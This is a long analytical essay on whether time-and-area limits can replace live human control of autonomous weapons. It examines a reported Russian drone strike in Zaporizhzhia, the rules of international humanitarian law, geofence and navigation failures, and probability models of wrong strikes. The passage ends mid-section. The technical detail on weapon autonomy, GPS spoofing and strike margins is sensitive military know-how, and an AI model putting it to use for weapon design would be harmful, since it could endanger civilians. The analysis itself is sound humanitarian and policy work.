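# Time and area limits on autonomous weapons as a substitute for live human control

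## What is a time and area limit meant to replace?

An autonomous weapon system selects and strikes targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, and some newer armed drones can do it over land with no radio link. Governments, militaries and humanitarian organisations have argued for more than ten years about how people can keep control of such attacks. One proposal is a time and area limit, which means that a person sets a period and a geographic zone before activation, and the weapon may not engage outside them. People then exercise their judgment when they set the limit, before the attack starts.

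A pilot several kilometres away uses the camera on a small attack drone to steer it towards a road behind the front. Close to the road, enemy jamming blocks the radio signal and the pilot loses the picture. Many drones would then crash or drift. This one carries a small computer and an image detector trained on military vehicles, so it flies on. It finds something on the road that matches and dives, and the pilot learns what it hit only later, if at all.

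Ukrainian drones can already finish an attack after Russian jamming has cut off the operator, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). This usually involves less autonomy than in the example. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that pilots still fly by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. The Russian V2U is reportedly closer to the example. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) lists it as a weapon that can find, choose and strike a target without an operator, even where radio control fails.

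Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes the best-known case so far, a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drones carried cameras but no antennas, so they had no communications link to lose. An operator had apparently programmed the flight to a particular petrol station, stored images of the terrain kept the drone on course, and near the end its computer picked the final target by itself. It was reportedly looking for propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) recounts that the drone failed to get round a building, exploded nearby and killed three civilians. The account rests on Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage, so the details may change. If it is right, people died next to the target even though the operators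 had aimed at a single petrol station, about as small an area as anyone would set.

### Live control, step by step

Live control means that a person watches through a working link and can approve, redirect or stop each strike as it happens. For a drone pilot it comes to five steps:

1. See. The camera picture reaches the pilot.
2. Identify. The pilot works out what the object is: an army truck, a farm truck, an ambulance.
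3. Decide. The pilot, or a commander looking at the same picture, chooses whether to strike, given what else is around.
4. Watch. Someone keeps looking while the weapon closes in.
5. Abort. If a bus pulls up beside the target, the pilot steers away or cancels.

Live human control needs two radio links, one to send pictures back to the pilot and one to carry the pilot's commands out. Losing either link removes most of that control, because a pilot without pictures can still send an abort command but won't know when to, and a pilot who can't send commands may see a mistake but can't stop it.

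How much human control is lost depends on when the link fails. If the pilot has already picked out a truck and the drone has locked on to it, a person has seen, identified and decided, and only watching and aborting are lost. That loss is real but lasts for seconds. If the link fails before anyone has chosen a target, as in the example, no person performs any of the five steps. The detector sees and identifies only in a narrow sense, by comparing what the camera picks up with a target profile, the general pattern (a shape, a heat signature, a radar emission) that triggers a strike. A profile for trucks contains nothing about who is in the truck or standing next to it. In place of a human decision, the drone applies a rule that someone wrote earlier and attacks if the match is good enough.

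### Kinds of weapon

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, has the most widely used definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track, prioritise and home in on them by itself. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets after activation. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon with a person standing by who can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

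*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* gives a definition close to the American one. The paper is by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict. Its definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. A drone that loses its link therefore counts as an autonomous weapon if it then searches for a target itself, but not if it was already in its final dive.

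Activation is the moment after which the weapon needs no further human action to select and strike a target. It can happen at a different time from launch. For example, a pilot can fly a drone for an hour before someone switches on its detector. If a crew sends out a drone that is set to search by itself whenever the link drops, activation comes when they enable that setting, because from then on the drone may strike without further human action.

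The gap between activation and strike matters most for loitering munitions, expendable armed aircraft that can wait or search over an area before diving on a target. One of these, the Israeli Harpy, has been able to find and destroy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the American definition.

The same weapon can move between these labels. An operator-supervised weapon, for example, is unsupervised for as long as its link to the operator is down. Anduril, a US defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out every step of an attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Early versions of another American munition, the Switchblade 600, could chase a selected target after losing the link, but operators flew them until the final dive.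 Analysts still disagree about whether the Turkish Kargu-2 attacked retreating forces in Libya with no data link to its operators, as a 2021 UN report suggested. Its manufacturer disputes that the weapon was acting autonomously. The ICRC's *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems*, a statement to the UN expert group that discusses these weapons, sensibly concludes that the measure should be the degree of human control, not how sophisticated the technology is.

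### Why militaries want to do without the link

Jamming is the obvious obstacle to live human control. A weapon that needs a continuous signal stops working wherever the enemy can block it, and those tend to be the places most worth attacking. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, since a drone that drops low for its attack often loses the line of sight to its pilot. The Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the ordinary causes of weapon failure, alongside software errors and decoys.

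Delay would be a problem even if every link were perfect. A ship under attack by several missiles at once may have only seconds to respond, too few for a person to approve each shot. American policy makes some allowance for this by letting certain operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against such attacks skip the special senior approval that other autonomous weapons need. The argument is much weaker for a drone hunting trucks, where waiting a few seconds for a human answer would usually do little harm.

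Radio signals also let the enemy detect an approaching drone from its video transmission and locate the crew from its transmitter on the ground. A drone designed to fly without transmitting cannot be under live control. According to Meduza, the drone that killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

The last reason for giving up live control is a shortage of pilots. If every drone needs a pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of drones. Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under one human operator, but one person can't watch twenty video feeds as closely as a pilot watches one. Unlike an army whose drones are jammed, which may have wanted to keep live control, an army short of pilots chooses to give it up while its radio links still work. A time and area limit therefore looks less reasonable as a way to save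 on staff than as a fallback for a jammed drone.

It is hard to tell how far armies have gone in removing live human control. The ICRC reports that nearly all autonomous weapons in use have a human supervisor in real time, and that most operate where there are no civilians. Until the Zaporizhzhia attack, armies in Ukraine had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on after an operator had chosen the target. One reported exception is a test, described in Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, in which a Ukrainian unit's autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck about two years before the story came out in June 2026. The source is a Ukrainian drone developer who spoke to New Scientist (Шподарева, *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, 2026), and a developer has reasons to want the story told. Ukrainian military officials maintain that people still decide on lethal force, while developers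 warn that autonomous weapons are getting closer (Radio Slobodna Evropa, *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, 2026). President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often.

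Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Some objects are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Others become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location, such as a farm truck carrying shells or a house with a machine gun in the window. Camera images are often enough to identify a tank, but finding out whether a truck is carrying shells usually takes information from another source.

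Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula determines what is excessive. Destroying a lone supply truck may justify almost no risk to a nearby family, while destroying a missile launcher about to fire may justify more, so the same object in the same place can be lawful to strike one day and unlawful the next.

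Precautions are the practical duties that go with the other two rules. Attackers must do what is feasible to check that the target is what they think it is, and must choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is the legal counterpart of the abort step, and the lack of a link to the weapon affects it more directly than the others.

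The ICRC reads all three rules as requiring human judgment about the particular situation, which people cannot hand to a machine. If nobody can exercise that judgment during the attack, someone has to exercise it beforehand for every strike the weapon might make.

### The case for deciding in advance

The strongest case for the proposal compares it to an artillery fire mission. An observer reports enemy vehicles in a line of trees. A commander checks what else is nearby and approves, and a battery fires. The shells may spend half a minute in the air, and with ordinary shells nobody can call them back. Armies still treat this as a human decision because the commander has already made the important judgment, that the place will hold enemy forces and few or no civilians for the next minute or so. If the commander knows a stretch of road just as well and lets a drone hunt there for just as short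 a time, then on this argument the drone has taken over no important decision. It might even do less harm than the shells, since it dives only at things that match its target profile, while shells burst on whatever is underneath them.

American policy already applies this reasoning on a small scale. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is guiding them. The Department of Defense still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area it can search when it switches on, contains only targets an operator selected. The seeker picks the final target, but because the basket is small and the timing is right, that target should be one the operator chose. A time and area limit could be seen as a larger basket searched for longer, which leaves open how much larger the basket can be.

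The artillery comparison also overlooks that a gunner knows roughly where and when the shells will land, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon does not know in advance what it will strike, or exactly when or where. A smaller area and a shorter period reduce this uncertainty but do not remove it. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The question is whether the drones may now hunt individual tanks in the same area. The boundary has not changed, but the commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists. Under the American definitions, a type of tank does not count as a specific target group, so a weapon sent to attack "any tank in this valley" counts as autonomous, even if the valley is small.

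People who recommend time and area limits can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. Suppose the drone in the opening example may engage only on two kilometres of road, for ten minutes.

The modest claim is that a time and area limit supports live control. The pilot is still watching, and the limit confines the damage if the pilot is slow or the detector goes wrong. Few people would object to this claim, but it doesn't cover what should happen once the pilot loses the video feed.

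A stronger claim is that the limit partly compensates for losing live control. After the link fails, the drone can hit only what is on those two kilometres during those ten minutes, far less than its range would allow. But an ambulance that turns on to the road in the sixth minute is still in danger. Anyone who defends this claim has to say how much risk remains and what other safeguards should cover it, such as a narrower target profile or a road already closed to civilians.

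The strongest claim is that the limit replaces live control because a commander who knew the road well enough has already achieved everything the pilot's watching was meant to achieve. Losing the link would then take away nothing that matters. This requires the commander to foresee at activation whatever a pilot would have noticed later, including the ambulance. An army relies on this claim when it sends out drones with no antennas and says that people remain in control of what the drones strike.

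## How does a weapon keep to a time and area limit?

Even if the commander knows the two kilometres of road well enough to foresee whatever will happen there in the next ten minutes, people on the neighbouring road are safe only if the drone strikes where it should and stops when it should. Armies publish little about how their weapons keep to these limits. Most of the public evidence comes from civil drones, many of which have a geofence, a software boundary meant to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

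### Four boundaries

The "area" in a time and area limit could mean any of four things:

- where the weapon may fly
- where its sensor may search for targets
- where it may strike
- where the effects of a strike (blast, fragments, fire) fall

For the drone on the road, all four are different. It takes off from a field perhaps ten kilometres away, so it crosses a lot of ground where it must not strike. Its camera sees past both ends of the permitted stretch, and its warhead throws fragments into the fields on either side.

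Confusing these boundaries leaves gaps. A rule about where the drone may fly does not protect the villages on its way unless another rule forbids strikes there. If the rule covers only searching, the drone could find a truck inside the zone, follow it out and hit it next to a school. A rule about striking has to refer to the target's position, since the drone can be inside the zone while the truck it is diving at is outside. Even then, a time and area limit restricts only where the weapon may strike, and people who live near the road also need a limit on where the fragments land.

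Civil regulators already keep some of these areas apart. *Operational volume, ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, a guidance page from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), asks drone operators to draw nested zones. The drone normally stays in the flight volume. A contingency volume surrounds it, and a drone that strays into this second zone must turn back. The ground risk buffer lies outside both, and the drone should come down there if it leaves the contingency volume. The more detailed *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, in the version that applied until October 2026, tells crews to end the flight before the drone crosses the outer edge of the contingency volume. The scheme has no search zone or strike zone because civil drones have no targets.

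### Knowing the place and the time

To keep to an area, a weapon needs an estimate of its own position, and to keep to a period it needs a clock. Satellite navigation such as GPS can supply both, but an enemy can jam or spoof it. Jamming drowns the signal in noise until the receiver can't work out a position. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) explains that spoofing sends a stronger, counterfeit signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Spoofing is more dangerous for a weapon with an area limit, because a drone can be over a village while its software calculates that it is in the middle of the permitted zone. With jamming, the software at least detects that it has no position.

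Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. The transmitters have a reach of 450 kilometres and, according to Livingstone, have diverted Ukrainian drones bound for Russian refineries and ports into NATO countries. One drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and twelve days later a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia. Russian drones go astray too. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports the Lithuanian president's account of a Gerbera drone that NATO jets shot down over Lithuania in September. A drone that searched for its own targets would search wherever the false signal led it.

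Some drones navigate without satellites. Those in the Zaporizhzhia attack reportedly relied on stored images of the terrain, which a radio jammer cannot affect. A drone can also track its movements from its last reliable position, but small errors add up the longer it flies.

A weapon can keep time much more easily than it can track its position. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by well under a second in an hour, so a weapon with its own clock can stop after ten minutes even if jamming has made its position estimate useless. But the clock must not take corrections from navigation satellites, because a counterfeit signal can carry a false time as well as a false position. Where jamming is heavy, the time limit is probably more dependable than the area limit.

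### The margin rule

No position estimate is exact, so a weapon that may strike right up to the line will sometimes hit things beyond it. The remedy is to keep strikes some distance inside:

**permitted strike zone = drawn zone − position error − effects radius, on every side**

The rule follows from the worst case. Suppose a target appears to be a distance *d* inside the boundary, but the estimate can be wrong by up to *e*. The target may then be only *d* − *e* inside. Fragments that travel up to *r* are sure to stay within the drawn zone only if *d* − *e* is at least *r*, so *d* has to be at least *e* + *r*.

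If a square zone is two kilometres on a side, and the weapon has a position error of 300 metres and an effects radius of 200 metres, the margin inside each edge is 500 metres. The weapon may then strike only within a central square one kilometre on a side, which is a quarter of the area that the commander drew. With the same margin, a ten-kilometre square would keep 81% of its area, while a one-kilometre square would have nothing left.

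This gives a commander who needs the weapon to search one square kilometre an incentive to draw a larger square, because that is easier than improving the navigation or using a smaller warhead. The commander then has to know about the civilians in all four square kilometres of the larger square, since fragments could land anywhere in it.

The rule works well under jamming, provided the software keeps its error estimate up to date. If the error grows from 300 to 800 metres, the margin becomes a kilometre, which leaves nothing of the two-kilometre square, and the weapon is not allowed to strike at all. The rule doesn't work under spoofing, because the software can subtract only the error it calculates, which may be a few metres when the true error is several kilometres.

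Slides from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, list three sources of position error for civil drones: a wrong estimate of where the aircraft is, a failure to hold the planned course, and a mistake in the planned path itself. The CAA also counts delays in the system, which matter because a drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second. A weapon adds at least one more error, in its estimate of where the target is relative to itself. Somebody also has to choose how cautious the margin should be. If the true error stays below 300 metres 95 times in 100, a 300-metre margin will be too small five times in 100.

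For a civil drone, the equivalent of the effects radius is the distance it could travel while falling. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, asks for a buffer at least as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone at 100 metres needs at least 100 metres of buffer around it.

### When the period ends

Under the Department of Defense's directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must terminate it or get more operator input before continuing. Terminating an engagement still leaves an armed drone in the air. There are five main things it could do next, and each depends on something different:

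| What the weapon does | What this needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Spare fuel, working navigation, a way to land with a live warhead | It may crash on the way, or on its own side |
| Ditches | An empty place to come down, chosen beforehand | The warhead may lie there unexploded |
| Self-destructs | A reliable fuze and nobody underneath | Debris falls on people, or the fuze fails, as some do in mines |
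| Self-deactivates | A mechanism that makes the warhead harmless | People who find it can't tell that it is harmless |
| Asks for renewed permission | A working link and an informed operator | Nobody answers |

Returning home shortens the mission. If a drone has an hour of battery and needs 15 minutes to get back, it can search for targets for at most 45 minutes, minus the time it took to fly out. Ditching and self-destruction avoid that loss of time, but both need ground where a falling or exploding weapon will hurt nobody. That ground may lie outside the strike zone, in which case the commander has to check a second area.

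Asking for renewed permission would bring a person back into the decision. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) says that someone needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a communication link or physical controls to intervene in an autonomous system. An operator who has seen no new pictures for ten minutes could renew the permission, but would be guessing. The weapon must also treat the lack of a reply as a refusal. Otherwise a jammed link would extend the period indefinitely, and the limit was meant for those conditions.

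The time limit needs a margin too, because a drone may be halfway through its dive when the period ends, and breaking off then could send the warhead into a place nobody has checked. Forbidding new dives shortly before the end is safer. If a dive takes 20 seconds, a drone with a ten-minute period may begin one only in the first nine minutes and 40 seconds.

### Software, fuel and orders

Software can enforce a boundary of almost any shape, and a commander can change the boundary for each mission. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a flight test in which an F-16 pilot flew straight at a geofence with the nose about five degrees down, so that the jet approached the fence and a minimum altitude at the same time. The software rolled the jet to about 60 degrees to turn it away from the fence, and pulled up before it reached the minimum altitude. The test is good evidence that software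 can override steering towards a boundary. But the software relies on an estimate of position, which an enemy will try to corrupt.

A drone's fuel or battery charge limits its flight time even if the software fails, which makes it a useful backup for the time limit. It limits area only very roughly. In ten minutes at 100 kilometres an hour, a drone can get almost 17 kilometres away in any direction, which makes a circle of about 870 square kilometres, and some loitering munitions can stay up for hours. Fuel is therefore nearly useless for keeping a drone on two kilometres of road.

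A limit that exists only in orders applies only to the crew. An order can stop soldiers from activating a drone near a town or after dark, but it has no effect on what the drone does once they have activated it.

Crews also bend written limits under pressure. *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, covers a drone show in Melbourne in July 2023. The operator's permission capped the show at 120 metres. To clear a boat's mast, the pilot raised it to 126 metres, noticed that this broke the limit and went ahead after a colleague said that nearby buildings gave some shielding. The wind plan was in an appendix to a document the crew seldom consulted before a show, and they took their last wind reading at ground level, 13 minutes before launch. The wind contributed to the accident that followed, but the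 height breach did not.

### Geofence failures

That show lost 427 of its 500 drones in the harbour. Drones that crossed the geofence were supposed to turn back automatically, and to cut their motors if they stayed outside. An exclusion zone beyond the fence was meant to contain any that fell. The operator based the width of such zones on the drone's top speed plus a tailwind of 8 metres per second, the permitted limit, but the wind over the harbour reached more than twice that. The ATSB calculated that a tailwind of twice the limit required a zone more than 100 metres wide. The pilot had left 47 to 54 metres, with a public jetty just beyond. Even in permitted wind, the operator's table required 70 metres at nearly the same height.

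False position data caused a smaller failure in Durham in March 2025, which the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) describes in *Uvify IFO* (2025). One of 540 show drones vibrated, possibly because of a worn motor, and its software wrongly calculated that it was descending. The drone applied more thrust and climbed out of the geofence to 196 metres, where an automatic cut-off stopped its motors. By then it was so high that it fell past the 60-metre-wide safety zone and landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond it.

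A fence can also be set in the wrong place. Before a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, the crew failed to send the final flight paths to the drones, which collided soon after take-off. One hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* includes the operator's finding that the whole show was rotated by 7°, which put the fence too close to the audience. The fence setting was also 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. A soldier who sets a strike zone in a hurry could make the same kind of mistake, and the weapon would then go to the wrong place even if it navigated perfectly.

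Accident reports can't give a failure rate for geofences, because they leave out the flights on which the geofence worked. A geofence sometimes works even when much else has gone wrong. In Sydney in May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones fell during a show after a radio problem degraded their position data. The operator told SBS News (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*) that none had escaped the safety boundary, because those that reached the geofence shut down and dropped into the water. The ATSB (2026), which expected to finish its investigation by the end of the year, lists collisions with the ground as well as water, but no injuries. Shutting down is reasonable over a cleared harbour, but much worse for a drone carrying a live warhead over a town.

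Simulations may not predict failures like these reliably. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested outdoors six failures that small drones had shown in simulation. Four recurred. The other two involved geofences, which worked as intended in the field. The simulation overstated the risk of failure in those two cases, but six cases are far too few to assume that it never understates it.

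A single fault can disable both the geofence and the crew's control. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident RPAS, Monday 23 June 2025* (2025) records an Australian training flight on which a drone stopped responding to commands, flew outside its geofence and was never recovered. On Salisbury Plain that December, a faulty navigation module on an experimental drone could not switch to another source of position data. The drone left its geofence, and attempts to restore accurate navigation failed. According to AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026), the operator on the ground confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area and then ended the flight. An operator could do neither with a weapon that had no communications link.

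## How much can a commander foresee at launch?

A weapon that stays within its time and area limits can still strike the wrong thing. Attackers are legally expected to foresee the effects of an attack, so the commander has to estimate which civilian objects the weapon will encounter and how often it will mistake one for a target.

The ICRC distinguishes reliability, how often a system fails, from predictability, how well people can foresee what it will do in a particular circumstance. A detector that is right 99 times in 100 may count as reliable, but nobody can predict what it will do over a valley without knowing what is in the valley. Limits on time and area make the outcome more predictable, and simple arithmetic can roughly estimate by how much.

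### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions. A look-alike is any protected object that resembles the target, such as a farm truck when the target is an army truck. Some look-alikes are in the zone at activation and others enter during the period, so the number the weapon may meet is:

**N = density × area + inflow × perimeter × time**

Density is the number of look-alikes per square kilometre. Inflow is the number that enter across each kilometre of the boundary in an hour. If *q* is the chance that the weapon strikes a look-alike it meets, the expected number of wrong strikes is:

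**λ = qN**

The weapon passes one look-alike without striking it with a chance of 1 − *q*, and passes all *N* with a chance of (1 − *q*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*qN*) when *q* is small. For a weapon that can strike repeatedly, or a group of weapons, the chance of at least one wrong strike is therefore:

**1 − e^(−λ)**

Military analysts have long used formulas of this kind. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002), by Jacques, who worked at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, assumes that false targets are scattered at random over a search area. Multiplying their density by the chance of attacking one gives a false attack rate per square kilometre. The chance of completing a search without a false attack falls exponentially as the area grows. The model leaves out traffic entering the area.

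Suppose density and inflow are both 0.5 and *q* is 0.01. A square two kilometres on a side contains an average of two look-alikes at activation, and one more enters in 15 minutes, so *N* is 3 and the chance of a wrong strike is about 3%. A square 50 kilometres on a side contains 1,250 at activation, and another 600 enter in six hours, so *N* is 1,850 and a weapon with enough ammunition would make an average of 18.5 wrong strikes.

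| Zone and period | N | Chance of a wrong strike, q = 0.01 | Chance of a wrong strike, q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km square, 15 minutes | 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 2 km square, 6 hours | 26 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 50 km square, 15 minutes | 1,275 | nearly certain | 12% |
| 50 km square, 6 hours | 1,850 | nearly certain | 17% |

With *q* at 0.01, these assumptions give 0.005 false attacks per square kilometre, the lowest rate Jacques simulated. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2002, so the last column assumes one that makes a hundredth as many mistakes. With that detector, the small zone is almost safe, but the large one still carries a 17% risk. To reduce that risk to 3%, the weapon would have to strike no more than about one in 60,000 of the look-alikes it encountered.

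The table also suggests that a short period does little to reduce the risk in a wide zone, because most of the look-alikes are already there at activation, but this holds only if the weapons can search the whole zone in that time. A single drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide covers 25 square kilometres in 15 minutes and 600 in six hours. Ignoring traffic, it would pass about 12 look-alikes in the shorter period and 300 in the longer one, for risks of 12% and 95% when *q* is 0.01. A short time limit therefore greatly reduces the risk from a lone drone in a wide zone. A large group of drones could search the same zone quickly, and then only a smaller area would reduce the risk much.

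### A weapon that can strike only once

A loitering munition destroys itself in its first strike, so it can make at most one mistake. For such a weapon, the more useful number is the chance that its strike, if it makes one, is wrong. If the zone contains *M* real targets and the weapon strikes each one it meets with a chance of *r*, that share is:

**qN / (qN + rM)**

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.01 again. With two real targets in the small zone, the share is 0.03 / (0.03 + 1.6), or about 2%. With ten in the large zone, it is 18.5 / (18.5 + 8), or about 70%.

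Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005) derived the same ratio in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*. In one of their examples, there are ten false targets for every real one. The munition has a 79% chance of attacking a real target and a 16% chance of attacking a false one, so about one strike in six is wrong, even though it attacks only about 1% of the false targets it meets.

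The share of wrong strikes depends on the number of look-alikes per real target, and the size of the zone affects it only indirectly. If the large zone had as many targets per square kilometre as the small one, it would contain 1,250 targets, and the share of wrong strikes would fall back to about 2%. But a commander usually draws a wide zone because nobody knows where the targets are, so the zone includes a lot of land with civilians and no enemy.

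A small zone serves no military purpose if it is in the wrong place. If the tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes ago have left, *M* is zero and any strike the drone makes is wrong. The small zone still limits the harm, because under the assumed numbers the drone has only a 3% chance of making a strike.

Planners can also reduce *q* by making the weapon more selective, though it will then miss more real targets. Kish and colleagues worked out this trade-off for one real target among an average of 25 false ones. The setting that gave the best chance of attacking the real target, 53.5%, also gave a 31.8% chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20% lowered the chance of attacking the real target only slightly, to 48.3%.

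Kish and colleagues' results also point to a danger in time limits. If designers care only about hitting targets and can vary the weapon's selectivity during the flight, the best strategy is to make it less selective as the end approaches, because an unused munition has achieved nothing. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. A strict cap on false attacks makes the best setting almost constant. In their example, varying the setting improved the chance of success by at most 3.4%, so an army would lose little by forbidding changes during flight.

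### How fast information ages

The commander's estimate of *N* is based on the most recent observation. *Damage Estimate Methodology* (2015), a US Joint Staff instruction on estimating civilian harm before a strike, describes such estimates as "perishable". Geometry gives a worst case for how quickly they go out of date.

Suppose soldiers have cleared all civilians from a circle of one-kilometre radius. Traffic at 60 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in 15 minutes. To guarantee that nobody drives into the circle in that time, the commander has to know about every vehicle within 16 kilometres of its centre, an area of about 800 square kilometres. For a radius *R*, a speed *v* and a time *t*, the area the commander has to know about is π(*R* + *vt*)².

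| Time since the last look | Distance traffic can cover | Area to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.5 km | 7 km² |
| 5 minutes | 5 km | 113 km² |
| 15 minutes | 15 km | 800 km² |
| 1 hour | 60 km | 11,700 km² |
| 6 hours | 360 km | 409,000 km² |

A few observers or a small drone might be able to watch all seven square kilometres during an artillery shell's half-minute flight, but nobody can watch the area in the last row, which is larger than Germany. The comparison with artillery therefore holds for very short periods and weakens quickly after that.

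A commander's information dates from the last observation, which may be well before activation. If the last pictures of a road are 20 minutes old when someone activates a drone for ten minutes, they will be half an hour old when the drone's time runs out, and the area to watch will have grown to about 3,000 square kilometres.

Barriers help more than watching does. If a river or minefield surrounds the circle and only two roads lead in, soldiers can close both roads, and nobody needs to know what is happening 16 kilometres away. People on foot are easier to allow for because, at five kilometres an hour, they cover only 1.25 kilometres in 15 minutes, which reduces the area to watch to about 16 square kilometres.

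Without barriers, a commander has to rely on what usually happens. The Joint Staff method does not account for passing cars, pedestrians or other civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty. Its advice is to study the "pattern of life", meaning when and where civilians usually gather, and avoid those times and places. This is sensible for a bomb with a known aim point, where someone may still be watching in the last seconds. With an autonomous weapon that has no communications link, the cars that the method leaves out can arrive at any time while the weapon is operating.

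The same instruction requires staff to check each target against the latest no-strike list, a register of places such as hospitals and schools that forces must not attack. A weapon with no communications link can carry only the list available when it was activated.

### Desert, open sea and city

The number of look-alikes varies far more from place to place than detectors are likely to differ from one another. The next table keeps *q* at 0.01 and, for simplicity, sets density and inflow to the same number as each other within each place. These values are assumptions too, chosen only to show the scale of the differences.

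| Place | Look-alikes per km² | Wrong strike in 2 km square, 15 minutes | Wrong strike in 50 km square, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.002 | 0.01% | 7% |
| Desert | 0.01 | 0.06% | 31% |
| Farmland, as in the first example | 0.5 | 3% | nearly certain |
| City | 200 | nearly certain | nearly certain |

The weapon may meet 1,200 look-alikes in 15 minutes in the small city zone, but only 37 in six hours in the large desert zone. A limit that looks strict can therefore expose far more civilians than one that looks loose, and no single limit on area or time could suit both places.

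Jacques expected a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert to have a much lower false attack rate than one searching for a command van near a highway intersection. The two cases differ in target as well as terrain. A Scud launcher is a large and unusual vehicle, while a command van looks like many other vans, so the number of look-alikes depends as much on the target profile as on the search area.

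Averages can mislead even in nearly empty places. Ships concentrate in straits, shipping lanes and fishing grounds, and desert traffic keeps to a few roads and wells. A two-kilometre square over a desert crossroads may contain more civilians than the hundred square kilometres around it. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could comply with the law outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments, and the table gives some support to its point about environments.

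### What the model leaves out

The model counts only protected objects that the weapon mistakes for targets. It leaves out people standing next to a real target, like the three who died in Zaporizhzhia. In a city, the danger to these people may be greater than the danger from mistaken targets, and a perfect tank detector would not protect them.

The calculation also assumes that traffic arrives at random at a constant average rate. Suppose a village holds a market one day in ten, when 30 look-alikes pass through the small zone, and none pass on other days. The average is still 3 a day. But when *q* is 0.01, the risk is 26% on market day and zero on the other nine, while a commander who knows only the average will expect 3% every day. Aid convoys and columns of refugees cause the same problem but don't follow a regular schedule.

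Errors also cluster, because a detector that mistakes one farm truck for an army truck will probably mistake the next truck of that model too. Jacques gives an example with three types of false target, which a munition attacks with chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, averaging 10% over the mix. If one munition has attacked an object by mistake, the chance that a second would also attack it rises to 14.5%, because the object probably belongs to a more confusing type.

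Correlated errors weaken one plausible safeguard, requiring two drones to agree before either strikes. If their errors were independent, both drones would mistake about 1% of false targets for real ones. With Jacques's numbers, the rate is about 1.45%, and it could be much higher for two copies of the same software looking from the same angle. Jacques recommends sending munitions in from different directions so they are less likely to share a mistake.

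The largest omission is probably the enemy, who can change all the numbers on purpose. Decoys beside houses draw strikes towards civilians. Hiding launchers in ordinary trucks pushes the attacker to use a broader target profile, which more civilian trucks will match. The ICRC adds that adversaries can trick machine-learning systems directly. Unlike random traffic, an opponent who works out where and when the drones hunt will react to the limit.

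### Detectors in unfamiliar conditions

Engineers can measure *q* only in the conditions they test, and detectors often do much worse in others. Most of the recent evidence uses average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if the box the detector draws overlaps the object closely enough.

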